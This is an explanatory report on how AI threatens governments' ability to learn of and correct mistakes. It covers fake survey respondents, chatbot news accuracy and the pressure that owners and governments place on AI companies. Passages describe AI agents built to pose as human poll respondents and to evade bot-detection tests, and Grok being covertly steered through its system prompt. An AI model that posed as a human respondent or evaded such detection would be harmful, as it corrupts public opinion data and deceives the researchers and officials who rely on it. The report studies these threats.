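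A letter that AI wrote can still express a real person's complaint. A resident who speaks little English might ask a chatbot to explain to the council that the water has given her children a rash. If the council threw out every letter that looked AI-written, it would lose some of the complaints it most needs. The council has to find out whether a real person holds the view and agreed to send the letter, and it cannot tell that from the text alone.

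Officials can partly avoid the problem by focusing less on how many letters they receive and more on what the letters report. One letter with a photograph of a corroded pipe is worth checking regardless of who sent it, and AI could help staff find it among 20,000 others. This does more to preserve officials' ability to detect problems than the public's ability to pressure them to act, which depends on how many people complain.

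### Fake answers to opinion polls

Polls try to represent everyone, including people who never write letters, but many now rely on volunteers who answer questions online for small payments. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI system that could answer in their place. It used a made-up age, income, education and home state, kept track of its earlier answers, and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

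Westwood could also control the system's answers. It named China as America's main military rival in 86 percent of trials, but in only 12 percent after he added one sentence telling it never to answer negatively about China. He calculated that between 10 and 52 such AI respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign.

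That number is so small because the race was so close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would overturn it. A lead that small was already within the poll's margin of error, so a careful reader would not have relied on it. If 60 percent of respondents instead wanted the old water treatment back and 40 percent did not, an operator would need 321 fake respondents, about one in six of the enlarged sample, to overturn the majority. Polls are therefore much harder to corrupt when a mistake has angered most of the public than when opinion is evenly divided.

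Westwood also gave his system the surveys himself. To distort a real poll, an operator would have to get accounts past a polling company's checks, keep them on its panel and have the company select them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he never tested whether this could be done. If a company draws 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, an operator needs more than 1,000 accounts on the panel to expect 17 in the sample. The objection is sound, although two of the critics have an interest in the answer, since one works for the survey company Prolific and the other used to advise it.

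Estimates of how many survey respondents are already AI vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study Prolific paid for flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that nobody could verify these results because Prolific had not let outside researchers use its detection tool.

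In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used 12 tests to detect AI agents answering surveys. They published their materials and, unlike most earlier researchers, first tried the tests on people they could see. Some tests were useless because too many humans failed them. The five best checked for signs such as an unnaturally even typing rhythm, or obedience to instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five. Online, the share ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk, with the other five platforms between about 9 and 20 percent. Some of those who failed were probably humans who looked up answers or pasted in text.

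Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build AI systems that could escape detection. Six who did not know the tests failed completely. A seventh, who knew all the tests and could practise, built a system that passed every test it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete each survey, while participants earned $1. The researchers conclude that such a system could not make money. That should deter people who want the payment, but not a government or company that wants to change the result. At $6.23 each, the 321 fake respondents in the water poll would cost about $2,000, plus the cost of getting them onto the panel.

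Better tests may help for a while. In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) asked humans and AI models questions that people tend to get wrong in characteristic ways, such as estimating how many African countries belong to the United Nations after seeing an irrelevant number. When given a random human and a random AI system, their program rated the AI as more likely to be a machine about 99 percent of the time, and 98 percent when the AI was Westwood's. Three questions worked about as well as eleven. But the questions are now public, and the experts' results suggest that an operator who knows a test can prepare for it.

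The surest protection is for the pollster to decide whom to ask. Westwood thinks polls that select people by home address are probably immune, because an AI system cannot volunteer for them. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes a similar point about two long-running American surveys that interview people face to face. Surveys that anyone can join are the least protected. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey that researchers shared online in September 2025. It collected 32 responses in three weeks and then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, most of them apparently from AI. A city that posted a water questionnaire on its website could expect the same.

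### What officials lose if they listen only to people they choose

If AI makes open channels unreliable, governments might depend more on people they have selected. They could bring randomly chosen citizens together to discuss a problem, and AI may make such discussions easier to run. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group in the United Kingdom wrote down their view of a political question. The AI drafted several statements meant to express what the group had in common, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one it expected to have the most support. The members criticised it, and the AI revised it.

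Participants generally preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The statements also took account of minority objections, which matters for error correction because the one person who knows about the lead in the water may start out in the minority. But a group can agree on something false. If everyone trusts the water department, they could agree on a fair and well-written statement that the water is safe when it contains lead.

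Researchers have since proposed many other uses. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which one author suggests that AI could help people turn everyday experience into arguments that officials recognise. Another group describes an assistant that would check facts and point out contradictions during a debate.

Selected groups and address-based polls cover only the questions that officials think to ask, and better technology cannot change that. No pollster asks about corroded pipes until someone has complained about them, and the complaint usually comes through a channel open to anyone. Governments can use selected samples to measure how many people share a known grievance, but they still need letters, calls and public meetings to learn of new ones.

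### How people discover that they share a problem

The political scientists Farrell and Han (2025) think in *AI and Democratic Publics* that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to randomly selected groups. Such a group disbands after giving its opinion, so nobody is left to make the government act on that opinion. Farrell and Han prefer Dewey's idea of a public, in which the people a problem affects are a potential public and become an actual one only when they recognise the problem and act together.

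Farrell and Han's example is ISAIAH, a coalition of religious and community groups in Minnesota that helped win a large expansion of the state's social programmes in 2023, when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate. A year earlier, the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion had angered some of the coalition's members and pleased others. Its former director thinks the coalition survived because its leaders had spent years negotiating their differences face to face. Its organisers met for four hours every other Monday.

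People also need a way to see that they belong to a public, and they have used coffee houses, newspapers, elections and surveys for this. Farrell and Han quote an earlier study's claim that publics are "evoked, even shaped" by the techniques that represent them. For example, when a poll measures widespread anger about the water, each angry resident also learns from it that others are angry, which makes a protest more likely.

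On this view, a swarm could distort the council's picture of what residents want and also keep residents from learning that they share a problem. Suppose the mother with brown water describes it on a neighbourhood page, and thirty friendly accounts from the swarm reply that their water is fine. She decides the fault is in her own house and calls a plumber. Other parents read the replies and do the same. Even an accurate poll a month later would find little concern about the water, because each family would blame its own pipes.

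Farrell and Han leave open whether AI will strengthen or weaken publics. AI might lead campaigns to send each group of voters a different message, which is cheaper than building an organisation but gives the groups no reason to support one another. It might also help an existing coalition find common aims, perhaps with a tool like the Habermas Machine. They concede that strong civic groups can also harm democracy, as some did in Germany before the Nazis took power.

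Their examples suggest that AI would have most difficulty imitating citizens who meet regularly in person, because a swarm that can write to the council as a thousand parents still cannot fill a church hall every other Monday. But such groups take a long time to become effective. Farrell and Han also describe how American patients, donor families and doctors argued for a decade over a formula for allocating donated kidneys before reaching a compromise that most could accept.

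## How much do people rely on AI systems for news, and how good are the answers?

Residents have to learn that something may be wrong with the water before they can complain to the council or find out that their neighbours share the problem. Some now learn this from an AI system, such as a chatbot or search summary, instead of from the newspaper that printed the doctor's results. If the system garbles the report, residents can miss the problem even though nobody has forged anything or tried to persuade anyone.

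### How many people get news from AI

Many more people use AI for news occasionally than depend on it. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its Digital News Report 2026. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, but only 1 percent call AI their main source. Using chatbots for news is more common in the youngest group (17 percent) than in the oldest (5 percent). It is also more common among people who already follow the news closely, which suggests that most users are adding a chatbot to their other sources.

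The pattern is similar in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. About half used chatbots, and 13 percent used them to get news. In 2025, fewer than 1 percent said they preferred chatbots to other sources of news, according to Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. In another Pew poll, reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1 percent said they turn first to chatbots when news breaks, while 36 percent named a news organisation they preferred, 28 percent a search engine and 19 percent social media. The share is higher in Britain, where one in five people now use AI to access news, though the BBC still dominates, according to *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026), an article about a survey by the regulator Ofcom.

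These figures leave out the AI summaries at the top of search results, which are the most common way people encounter AI answers. Six in ten American adults told Pew that they read these summaries, which appear whether or not anyone asks for them. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns its summaries off for some searches about breaking news and shows links to news reports instead. A parent who searched for the city's water on the day of the doctor's report might therefore see the newspaper's headline, but get an AI summary a week later when searching for what lead does to a toddler.

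The Reuters Institute found that 44 percent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of everyone else. But the Pew Research Center found that only 24 percent of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true, and about half at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate.

Users could protect themselves by checking the original source. Across 27 markets, 9 percent of people use chatbots for news, and 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the source, which is nearly half of the users. They may overstate how often they check. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, cites an estimate that people click about one in twenty of the links in AI answers.

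### What the broadcasters' audits found

The best-known figures on accuracy come from two studies by public broadcasters, and people often confuse them. The BBC did the first alone and published it in February 2025. Its journalists found significant issues in 51 percent of chatbots' answers to questions about the news, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19 percent introduced factual errors, and 13 percent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

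The second study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and journalists rated 2,709 answers. The BBC's share of the results can be compared with those of its first study.

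| Answers rated | Number | Any significant issue | Significant issue with accuracy | Significant lack of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, first study | 362 | 51% | 31% | 22% |
| BBC, second study | 237 | 37% | 25% | 13% |
| All broadcasters, second study | 2,709 | 45% | 20% | 14% |

The chatbots improved in about six months, even though the BBC used paid versions of three of them in the first study and free versions in the second.

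The 45 percent figure counts sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it can include answers that are true. Sourcing problems were the largest category, affecting 31 percent of answers, and included links that did not support a claim and answers with no links at all. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), a press release, nonetheless presented the 45 percent as how often assistants misrepresent the news. Gemini raised the sourcing average a great deal, with significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, against 24 percent or less for the others. The four chatbots were about equally accurate, with significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of answers.

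The broadcasters also had reasons to be strict, because they compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. They told the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible. Ordinary users seldom do this, and it may have made sourcing harder. Nobody rated newspaper articles or search results by the same rules, so the studies cannot show whether chatbots are worse than the alternatives.

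Still, some errors were plain. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the four chatbots named him as the current pope in at least one answer, and Copilot did so while giving the date of his death. The chatbots did worst on fast-moving or disputed subjects. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar had significant issues, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. News of a government's mistake is usually more like news of the earthquake, because the facts change from day to day and officials dispute them.

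When two broadcasters asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it answered that this had not happened and that they might be thinking of a science-fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of a planned eight days. This answer is particularly relevant to error correction because, even though nobody had lied, a user who believed it would have rejected a true report as misinformation, just as if a politician had falsely called the report fake.

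Chatbots could reduce the harm by declining to answer when they lack reliable information. They declined only 17 of the broadcasters' 3,113 questions, and the journalists often found their tone too confident. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, also says chatbots have "a confidence problem". Errors can hurt publishers too. In a separate BBC survey, 42 percent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. The newspaper that reported the lead correctly might therefore lose credibility because of a chatbot's mistake.

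### Newer chatbots and breaking news

By early 2026 the best chatbots could answer most factual questions about the day's news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots from 9 to 22 February. Each day, the researchers used an AI model to turn new articles from six BBC services in different languages into multiple-choice questions with five options. The questions were about details such as a date, a place or a number. All six chatbots could search the web, and each answered 2,100 questions.

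Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, Grok 4 95.0 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 percent. GPT-5 scored 85.0 percent and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0 percent. The best earlier systems had scored roughly 70 to 80 percent on comparable tests.

Multiple choice makes the task easier, because a chatbot can rule out unlikely answers. With web search off, chatbots still chose the right option 51 to 61 percent of the time, even though the events happened after their training ended. Guessing would give 20 percent. Parents asking about their water do not supply five possible answers. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options in a one-day check, the best systems lost 11 to 13 percent, which would bring a score of 95 down to about 83. The BBC is also easy for search tools to find. A small newspaper's report on the water would probably be harder to find, so chatbots would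 probably do worse on it.

More than 70 percent of the errors came from failing to find the right source. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always answered correctly. Finding sources was hardest in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79 percent, against 89 to 91 percent in the other languages tested. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details from the local reports. Suzgun and colleagues did not test India's regional languages, but chatbots may well do worse still in them, because many have less material online than Hindi. Besley and Burgess linked newspapers in those languages to stronger disaster relief.

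The chatbots were much less accurate when a question contained a mistake. The researchers changed a detail in some questions to create a false premise, as a user who misremembered a story might. Systems that had answered 88 to 96 percent of sound questions correctly got only 19 to 70 percent of these right. The worst system answered as if the false detail were true 64 percent of the time. The system that was best at spotting false details caught 80 percent of them but was only second best at giving correct answers. The system that gave the most correct answers caught just 59 percent but was better at finding the right article.

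The overall harm depends on how often people ask questions that contain a mistake. If a chatbot answers 95 percent of sound questions correctly and 50 percent of mistaken ones, and one question in ten is mistaken, it answers 90.5 percent correctly overall. But people do not make these mistakes at random. If thirty fake accounts have convinced parents that their own pipes are at fault, many will ask a chatbot how to repair them, and a chatbot that accepts the premise will give good plumbing advice without mentioning the city's water.

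Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and can subtly lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Multiple-choice tests of dates and numbers would miss these failures.

### Where the answers come from

AI systems sometimes cite pages that no person wrote, so a reader who sees several links may wrongly assume that several people have looked into the matter. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and ran the pages they cited through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified about 16 percent of the pages as AI-written, with the highest share for questions about the environment.

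People who avoid chatbots still encounter AI-written text. Suzgun and colleagues cite a study of 1,500 American newspapers which found that AI had written at least part of about 9 percent of new articles, mostly at smaller local outlets and usually without disclosure, though no detector is perfect. AI-written pages are not necessarily wrong. The greater worry is that three of them may all be rewrites of one water department press release, making a single claim seem to have three sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention evidence that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. If so, the pages chatbots can read are less reliable on average than the web as a whole.

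AI systems' citations are also concentrated among fewer outlets than readers' visits. Carragher compiled ownership data covering 9,761 news websites and 77 countries, and compared visits with citations by seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. The comparison uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use to measure market concentration. The index adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share, so it is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero when many small firms divide the market. If four newspapers get 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of visits, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If an AI system gives them 60, 20, 15 and 5 percent of its citations, the index is 4,250, or about 1.4 times as high.

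In the main data, which cover five of the systems, the median ratio ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. Grouping outlets by owner lowered the range to between 1.11 and 1.79. Carragher also estimated that concentration of ownership, measured by visits, would rise by 33.3 percent if all search traffic in the United States passed through Google's AI Overviews and readers followed its citations. The merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raised concentration by 9.9 percent.

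The scenario is an upper limit, since not all searches produce an AI summary and Carragher has no evidence yet that visits follow citations. Some of the measured concentration may be unavoidable, because an AI answer has room for only a few links. The questions were mostly in English and weighted towards the United States. The ownership records cover only 28.8 percent of the websites, though those websites receive 70.1 percent of the visits.

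AI systems also tend to favour the same outlets as one another. Within a typical country, an AI system's ranking of outlets correlated at 0.51 with their ranking by visits. If popularity were all that two systems' rankings had in common, they would correlate at about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51), but they correlated at 0.65. Part of this agreement may come from the test, since all the systems answered questions from the same collection and would tend to cite outlets that cover those subjects. However, Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots drew on noticeably different sources for the same news, and Carragher notes that people who consult several systems see a wider range of outlets than those who rely on one.

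The language of the question also affects which outlets AI systems cite. In a smaller set of questions that people wrote in their country's language, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.01 times as often as their share of visits would predict, but commercial outlets of similar size only 0.61 times as often. Russia and China account for most of the difference. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English did.

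### Why shared errors matter even when the answers are good

A society can become worse at correcting its mistakes even as each of its members becomes better informed. Suppose 1,001 residents vote on whether to return to the old water treatment. If each independently has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time. If they all instead follow one AI system that is right 90 percent of the time, each resident is right much more often, but the majority is right only 90 percent of the time.

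The followers' mistakes would also be harder to discover, because when everyone follows the same system, a wrong decision is unanimous and nobody is in a position to notice it. Independent residents can also decide wrongly, but hundreds of them will have voted the other way and can keep asking for another test.

Complete reliance is a long way off, but partial reliance can also do damage. Suppose that 100 residents follow the system and the other 901 judge for themselves. When the system is wrong, all 501 votes needed for a correct majority must come from the 901, who cast only about 496 correct votes on average. The majority is right in about 37 percent of these cases, which lowers its overall accuracy from 99.9 percent to about 94 percent. The drop is this large because the other residents are only slightly better than chance. If each of them is right 60 percent of the time, the majority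 is still right more than 99 percent of the time when the system is wrong.

Statisticians describe the loss as a fall in the effective number of independent judgments. Averaging *n* independent judgments divides their variance (a measure of how widely they scatter) by *n*. If the correlation between any two judgments is *r*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the average is only as reliable as the average of

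*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judgments. For 1,000 people, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective number to about 91, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces it to about 10. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 100 in the first case and 10 in the second.

Fairly modest reliance on AI could produce such correlations. Suppose a random tenth of people take their view from one system, the system is as accurate as everyone else, and the others judge independently. The chance that two people both rely on the system is then 0.1 × 0.1, which gives a correlation of 0.01. A correlation of 0.1 would require about 32 percent of people to rely on it. Actual reliance is more dispersed than this, since people use different chatbots and do not believe everything they read there.

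People's judgments were not independent before AI either. Carragher found that the BBC receives 40 percent of visits to the British news websites whose owners are known. If the BBC makes a mistake, millions of people may believe it, so a reader who switches from the BBC to a chatbot does not obviously make people's judgments less independent.

But a broadcaster's mistake is public, so rivals, experts and the people it concerns can all see the same words and complain about them. In the broadcasters' second study, ChatGPT wrongly said that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation only after a court cleared the man convicted of the murder. The police had reopened it while his appeal was under way. The BBC journalist who rated the answer called it unfair to the police and said that it "would lead to an editorial complaint". The police could not have complained about an answer they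 never saw, and the next person to ask might have got a different one.

People may also stop checking as AI systems do more of the work of finding and judging information. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google's AI researchers, Marchal, Chan and colleagues warn that human review of such systems could become obsolete and that people could lose the skills it requires. They also think that well-designed systems could improve collective decisions, and propose that people should be able to test an AI's claims and trace their sources.

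Wihbey (2024) argues in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* that AI models learn from records of the past, while democracies often depend on knowledge that nobody has yet put into words. The mother with brown water may know something that appears in no document. Web search partly solves this problem because it lets a chatbot find today's newspaper. Suzgun and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percent without search. But search can find the mother's complaint only after someone has published it.

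### Compared with what people would otherwise read

The best evidence in favour of AI answers comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which found in randomised trials that chatbots improve political knowledge as much as internet search does. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly half of AI answers mislead people. The trials and the broadcasters' results differ partly because the broadcasters counted bad links and missing context, and someone can learn a true fact from an answer that has both.

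The trials compared chatbots with search, but not everyone who asks a chatbot would otherwise have searched. *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that, across the countries in the Digital News Report 2026, social media and video networks have overtaken news organisations' own websites and apps as a source of online news, and 54 percent of people use them. Suppose a chatbot answers parents' questions about their water correctly 85 percent of the time, the newspaper 95 percent, and a neighbourhood page full of rumours 60 percent. If parents would otherwise have used one of those two sources, the chatbot leaves them better informed on average unless more than about 71 percent would have read the newspaper.

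Nobody knows how many people use chatbots instead of newspapers and how many use both. People who follow the news closely are the most likely to use chatbots for it, so many users would probably have read a newspaper anyway, but many seem to use both. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42 percent ask follow-up questions, which is the most common use, and 34 percent ask for summaries. A parent who reads a doctor's results in the newspaper and then asks a chatbot what the numbers mean for a two-year-old still gets the newspaper's reporting, and may learn something it left out.

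A third of those users also ask chatbots whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks especially high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which have little press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Good answers could help people there find the few reliable outlets, but bad ones could lead them to distrust accurate reports they had already found.

The trials also don't show whether chatbot users tend to make the same mistakes as each other, because they measured how much people learned on average. Suppose that search users and chatbot users are both wrong about one question in ten, so their average scores are the same. If the search users have read different pages, they may be wrong about different questions, and most of them can still correct someone else's mistake. But if the chatbot users have all received the same answers, they will all be wrong about the same question,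 and none of them will be able to correct the others.

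## Do a few AI companies make the supply of information easier to control?

When an AI system gives many people the same wrong answer, the error may be deliberate. City officials who wanted to hide lead in the water would once have had to silence every newspaper and radio station that knew about it. If most residents got their news from four AI systems, the officials might need to pressure only four companies.

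### What it costs to silence the press

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, by the economists Besley and Prat (2006), models when a government can afford to capture the media. In the model, several news outlets have proof that the government is bad, and the government privately offers to pay each one to suppress it. Outlets that publish the story share its audience equally. If even one publishes, every voter learns the truth and the government loses the election.

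Suppose that hiding a failure is worth 100 to the government and that the whole audience for the story is worth 10. The government has to pay each outlet 10 to stay silent, because an outlet that expects the others to stay silent can earn the full 10 by publishing alone. This is true even if there are five outlets and each would earn only 2 if they all published. Silencing five outlets therefore costs 50, which the government would be willing to pay, but silencing twenty would cost 200, more than hiding the failure is worth.

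In general, the government can capture the press only if

*n* × *τ* × *a* ≤ *r*,

where *n* is the number of outlets, *a* is the value of the whole audience and *r* is the value of staying in power. The remaining term, *τ*, is what the government must spend to give an outlet one unit of benefit. It was 1 in the example. If strict bribery laws raise it to 4, each outlet costs 40 and the government can afford to silence only two. If the government can instead do owners a favour worth 10 at a cost to itself of 2, it can silence all twenty for 40.

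Besley and Prat count such favours as payments. The carmaker FIAT, for example, controlled two of Italy's three largest newspapers until 2003 and stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports. Governments can also offer access, such as exclusive interviews, though an interview is worth less to each outlet when many others get one.

The model fits the bribery records of Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief in Peru under Alberto Fujimori, who paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. It also fits Besley and Prat's comparison of 88 countries. Where the five largest newspaper companies held more than 75 percent of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. This does not prove that concentration protects rulers, because a long-serving ruler can also close newspapers or help friends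 buy them.

### How well the model fits AI companies

AI companies do not find the news themselves. The newspaper that reported the lead could still print its story if every chatbot ignored it, so to suppress the story the city would have to silence both the newspaper and the chatbots. Very few people call AI their main source of news yet, so for now chatbots mostly add to the number of suppliers.

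If people came to depend on AI for news, the companies might cost less to silence than newspapers, and not only because there are fewer of them. A newspaper wins readers by being the only one to report a scandal. Most people use chatbots for other things, and few would switch because another chatbot told them about the city's water. Suppose five AI companies supplied all the news and each would gain only 2 from being the only one to report the failure. Silencing all five would cost 10, compared with 200 for the twenty newspapers.

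AI companies also want contracts, permits for data centres and favourable rules from governments. Besley and Prat expect media firms with varied business interests to be easier to influence, because a government has more ways to reward them. They also show that high start-up costs make capture more likely by keeping out competitors, and training a leading AI model costs far more than starting a local newspaper. But an AI company caught hiding the news might lose customers who pay for help with their work.

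Besley and Prat's model assumes that one honest outlet informs every voter, which is a poor fit for chatbots. If four of five equally popular chatbots suppressed a story, 80 percent of users would not hear it from their own chatbot, though the other 20 percent might still be enough to decide an election. The model also assumes that nobody can fabricate news, so it covers the suppression of true reports but not the spread of false ones.

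Adding suppliers can make capture harder. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders propose that governments build their own AI models as public services alongside private ones, as Singapore and Switzerland are doing. But Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the easiest for a government to influence unless rules protect their independence, as they do for the BBC. Without such rules, a public model would add a supplier that the government already controlled.

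### Owners

An owner can change a chatbot's answers without paying anyone. Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours on 14 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). When a user asked why Grok was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

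Grok's account of its instructions was close to the truth, though chatbots' accounts of this kind are often unreliable. The next night xAI announced that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt early on 14 May had directed it to give a specific answer on a political topic. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the company also admitted the change had bypassed its review process. Users had noticed the problem within hours, and the company explained it in less than two days.

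The explanation did not name the person responsible. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) treats the episode as a deliberate attempt to promote Musk's politics. Musk had previously accused South African politicians of encouraging the genocide of white people, but that does not establish who changed the prompt.

The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to monitor the chatbot around the clock, but further problems followed. An opinion article in The New Republic (2026) cites a PolitiFact list of four times when changes to Grok had brought it closer to Musk's views. The first, in February 2025, was an instruction not to name Musk as a leading source of misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorized change then too, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted. The second was the South African episode.

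In July 2025 xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt to encourage politically incorrect answers, and Grok praised Hitler for much of a day before the company removed the instruction. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. A blunt instruction can therefore have effects its author did not intend. Days later, TechCrunch found that the new Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. Reporters could see this because Grok displayed its reasoning.

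Outsiders caught these changes without any access to xAI's computers, which is good evidence that crude steering is hard to hide. It is weaker evidence about subtle steering, because nobody can list the cases that nobody has found. Ball and Hackemann describe three stages at which a company can control a model:

- **Filtering the training data.** This takes the most money and skill and has the deepest effect, because the model never learns what the company has removed.
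- **Training the model to prefer certain answers.** This is cheaper and still lasts, though people can sometimes undo it with more training.
- **Changing the system prompt or adding a filter.** This is quick and easy but superficial.

Grok's owner was caught slanting the chatbot through its prompt, where a slant is easiest to detect. A slant from either kind of training would leave no suspicious sentence for a journalist to find. But it might do less to hide breaking news, because a chatbot with web search can still find a newspaper report that its training data lacked. In the eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion, a hidden instruction barely changed users' opinions.

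### Governments

Governments can put pressure on AI companies through contracts and regulation. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). The models must be accurate, acknowledge uncertainty and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A company that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for its system's removal.

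The order applies only to federal purchases, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate private AI. But Trump encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company that sells the same model to agencies and the public has a reason to change it for both.

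In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required agencies to put the two principles into new contracts, to update their buying procedures by 11 March 2026, and to give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) applied the memo to its contracts in May.

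The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, may extend the pressure to chatbots that the government does not buy. In July 2026 the FTC proposed that a company may be deceiving its customers if it distorts a chatbot's answers to serve "undisclosed ideological objectives". The public had until the end of that month to comment.

There is a reasonable case for both measures. The changes to Grok were objectionable because they steered its answers in secret, which the FTC's proposal appears to cover. Under the order, a company can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing its model's ideological judgments, for example by sharing the system prompt. If the public could see these disclosures, slanted answers would be easier to find.

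The government decides which answers are biased, even though its own mistakes are among the things chatbots need to report. In the month Trump signed the order, Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. According to The New Republic, he suggested that such answers might be consumer fraud. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that "the government may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) goes further, treating the order as attempted capture, comparable to how earlier regimes manipulated other media.

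In Besley and Prat's terms, contracts make *τ* small, because the government was going to buy AI anyway and can reward one company over another at little extra cost. The New Republic also reports that the administration cut off the whole federal government from Anthropic after the company refused a Pentagon demand. A federal judge, Rita Lin, called the government's treatment of the company "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and the two sides later reached an agreement. Courts can therefore limit this kind of pressure, but a company may give in rather than go through a lawsuit.

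The government published the order within days, but how companies responded is much harder to see. The New Republic says companies have been over-complying, and points out that Meta advertised its Llama 4 model as having a political lean "comparable to Grok". But Meta did so in April 2025, three months before the order, so the order can't have been the cause, though the broader political climate might have been. The December memo suggests that agencies could ask companies about changes they made to comply with other governments' regulations, but its list has no equivalent question about changes made to satisfy the US government.

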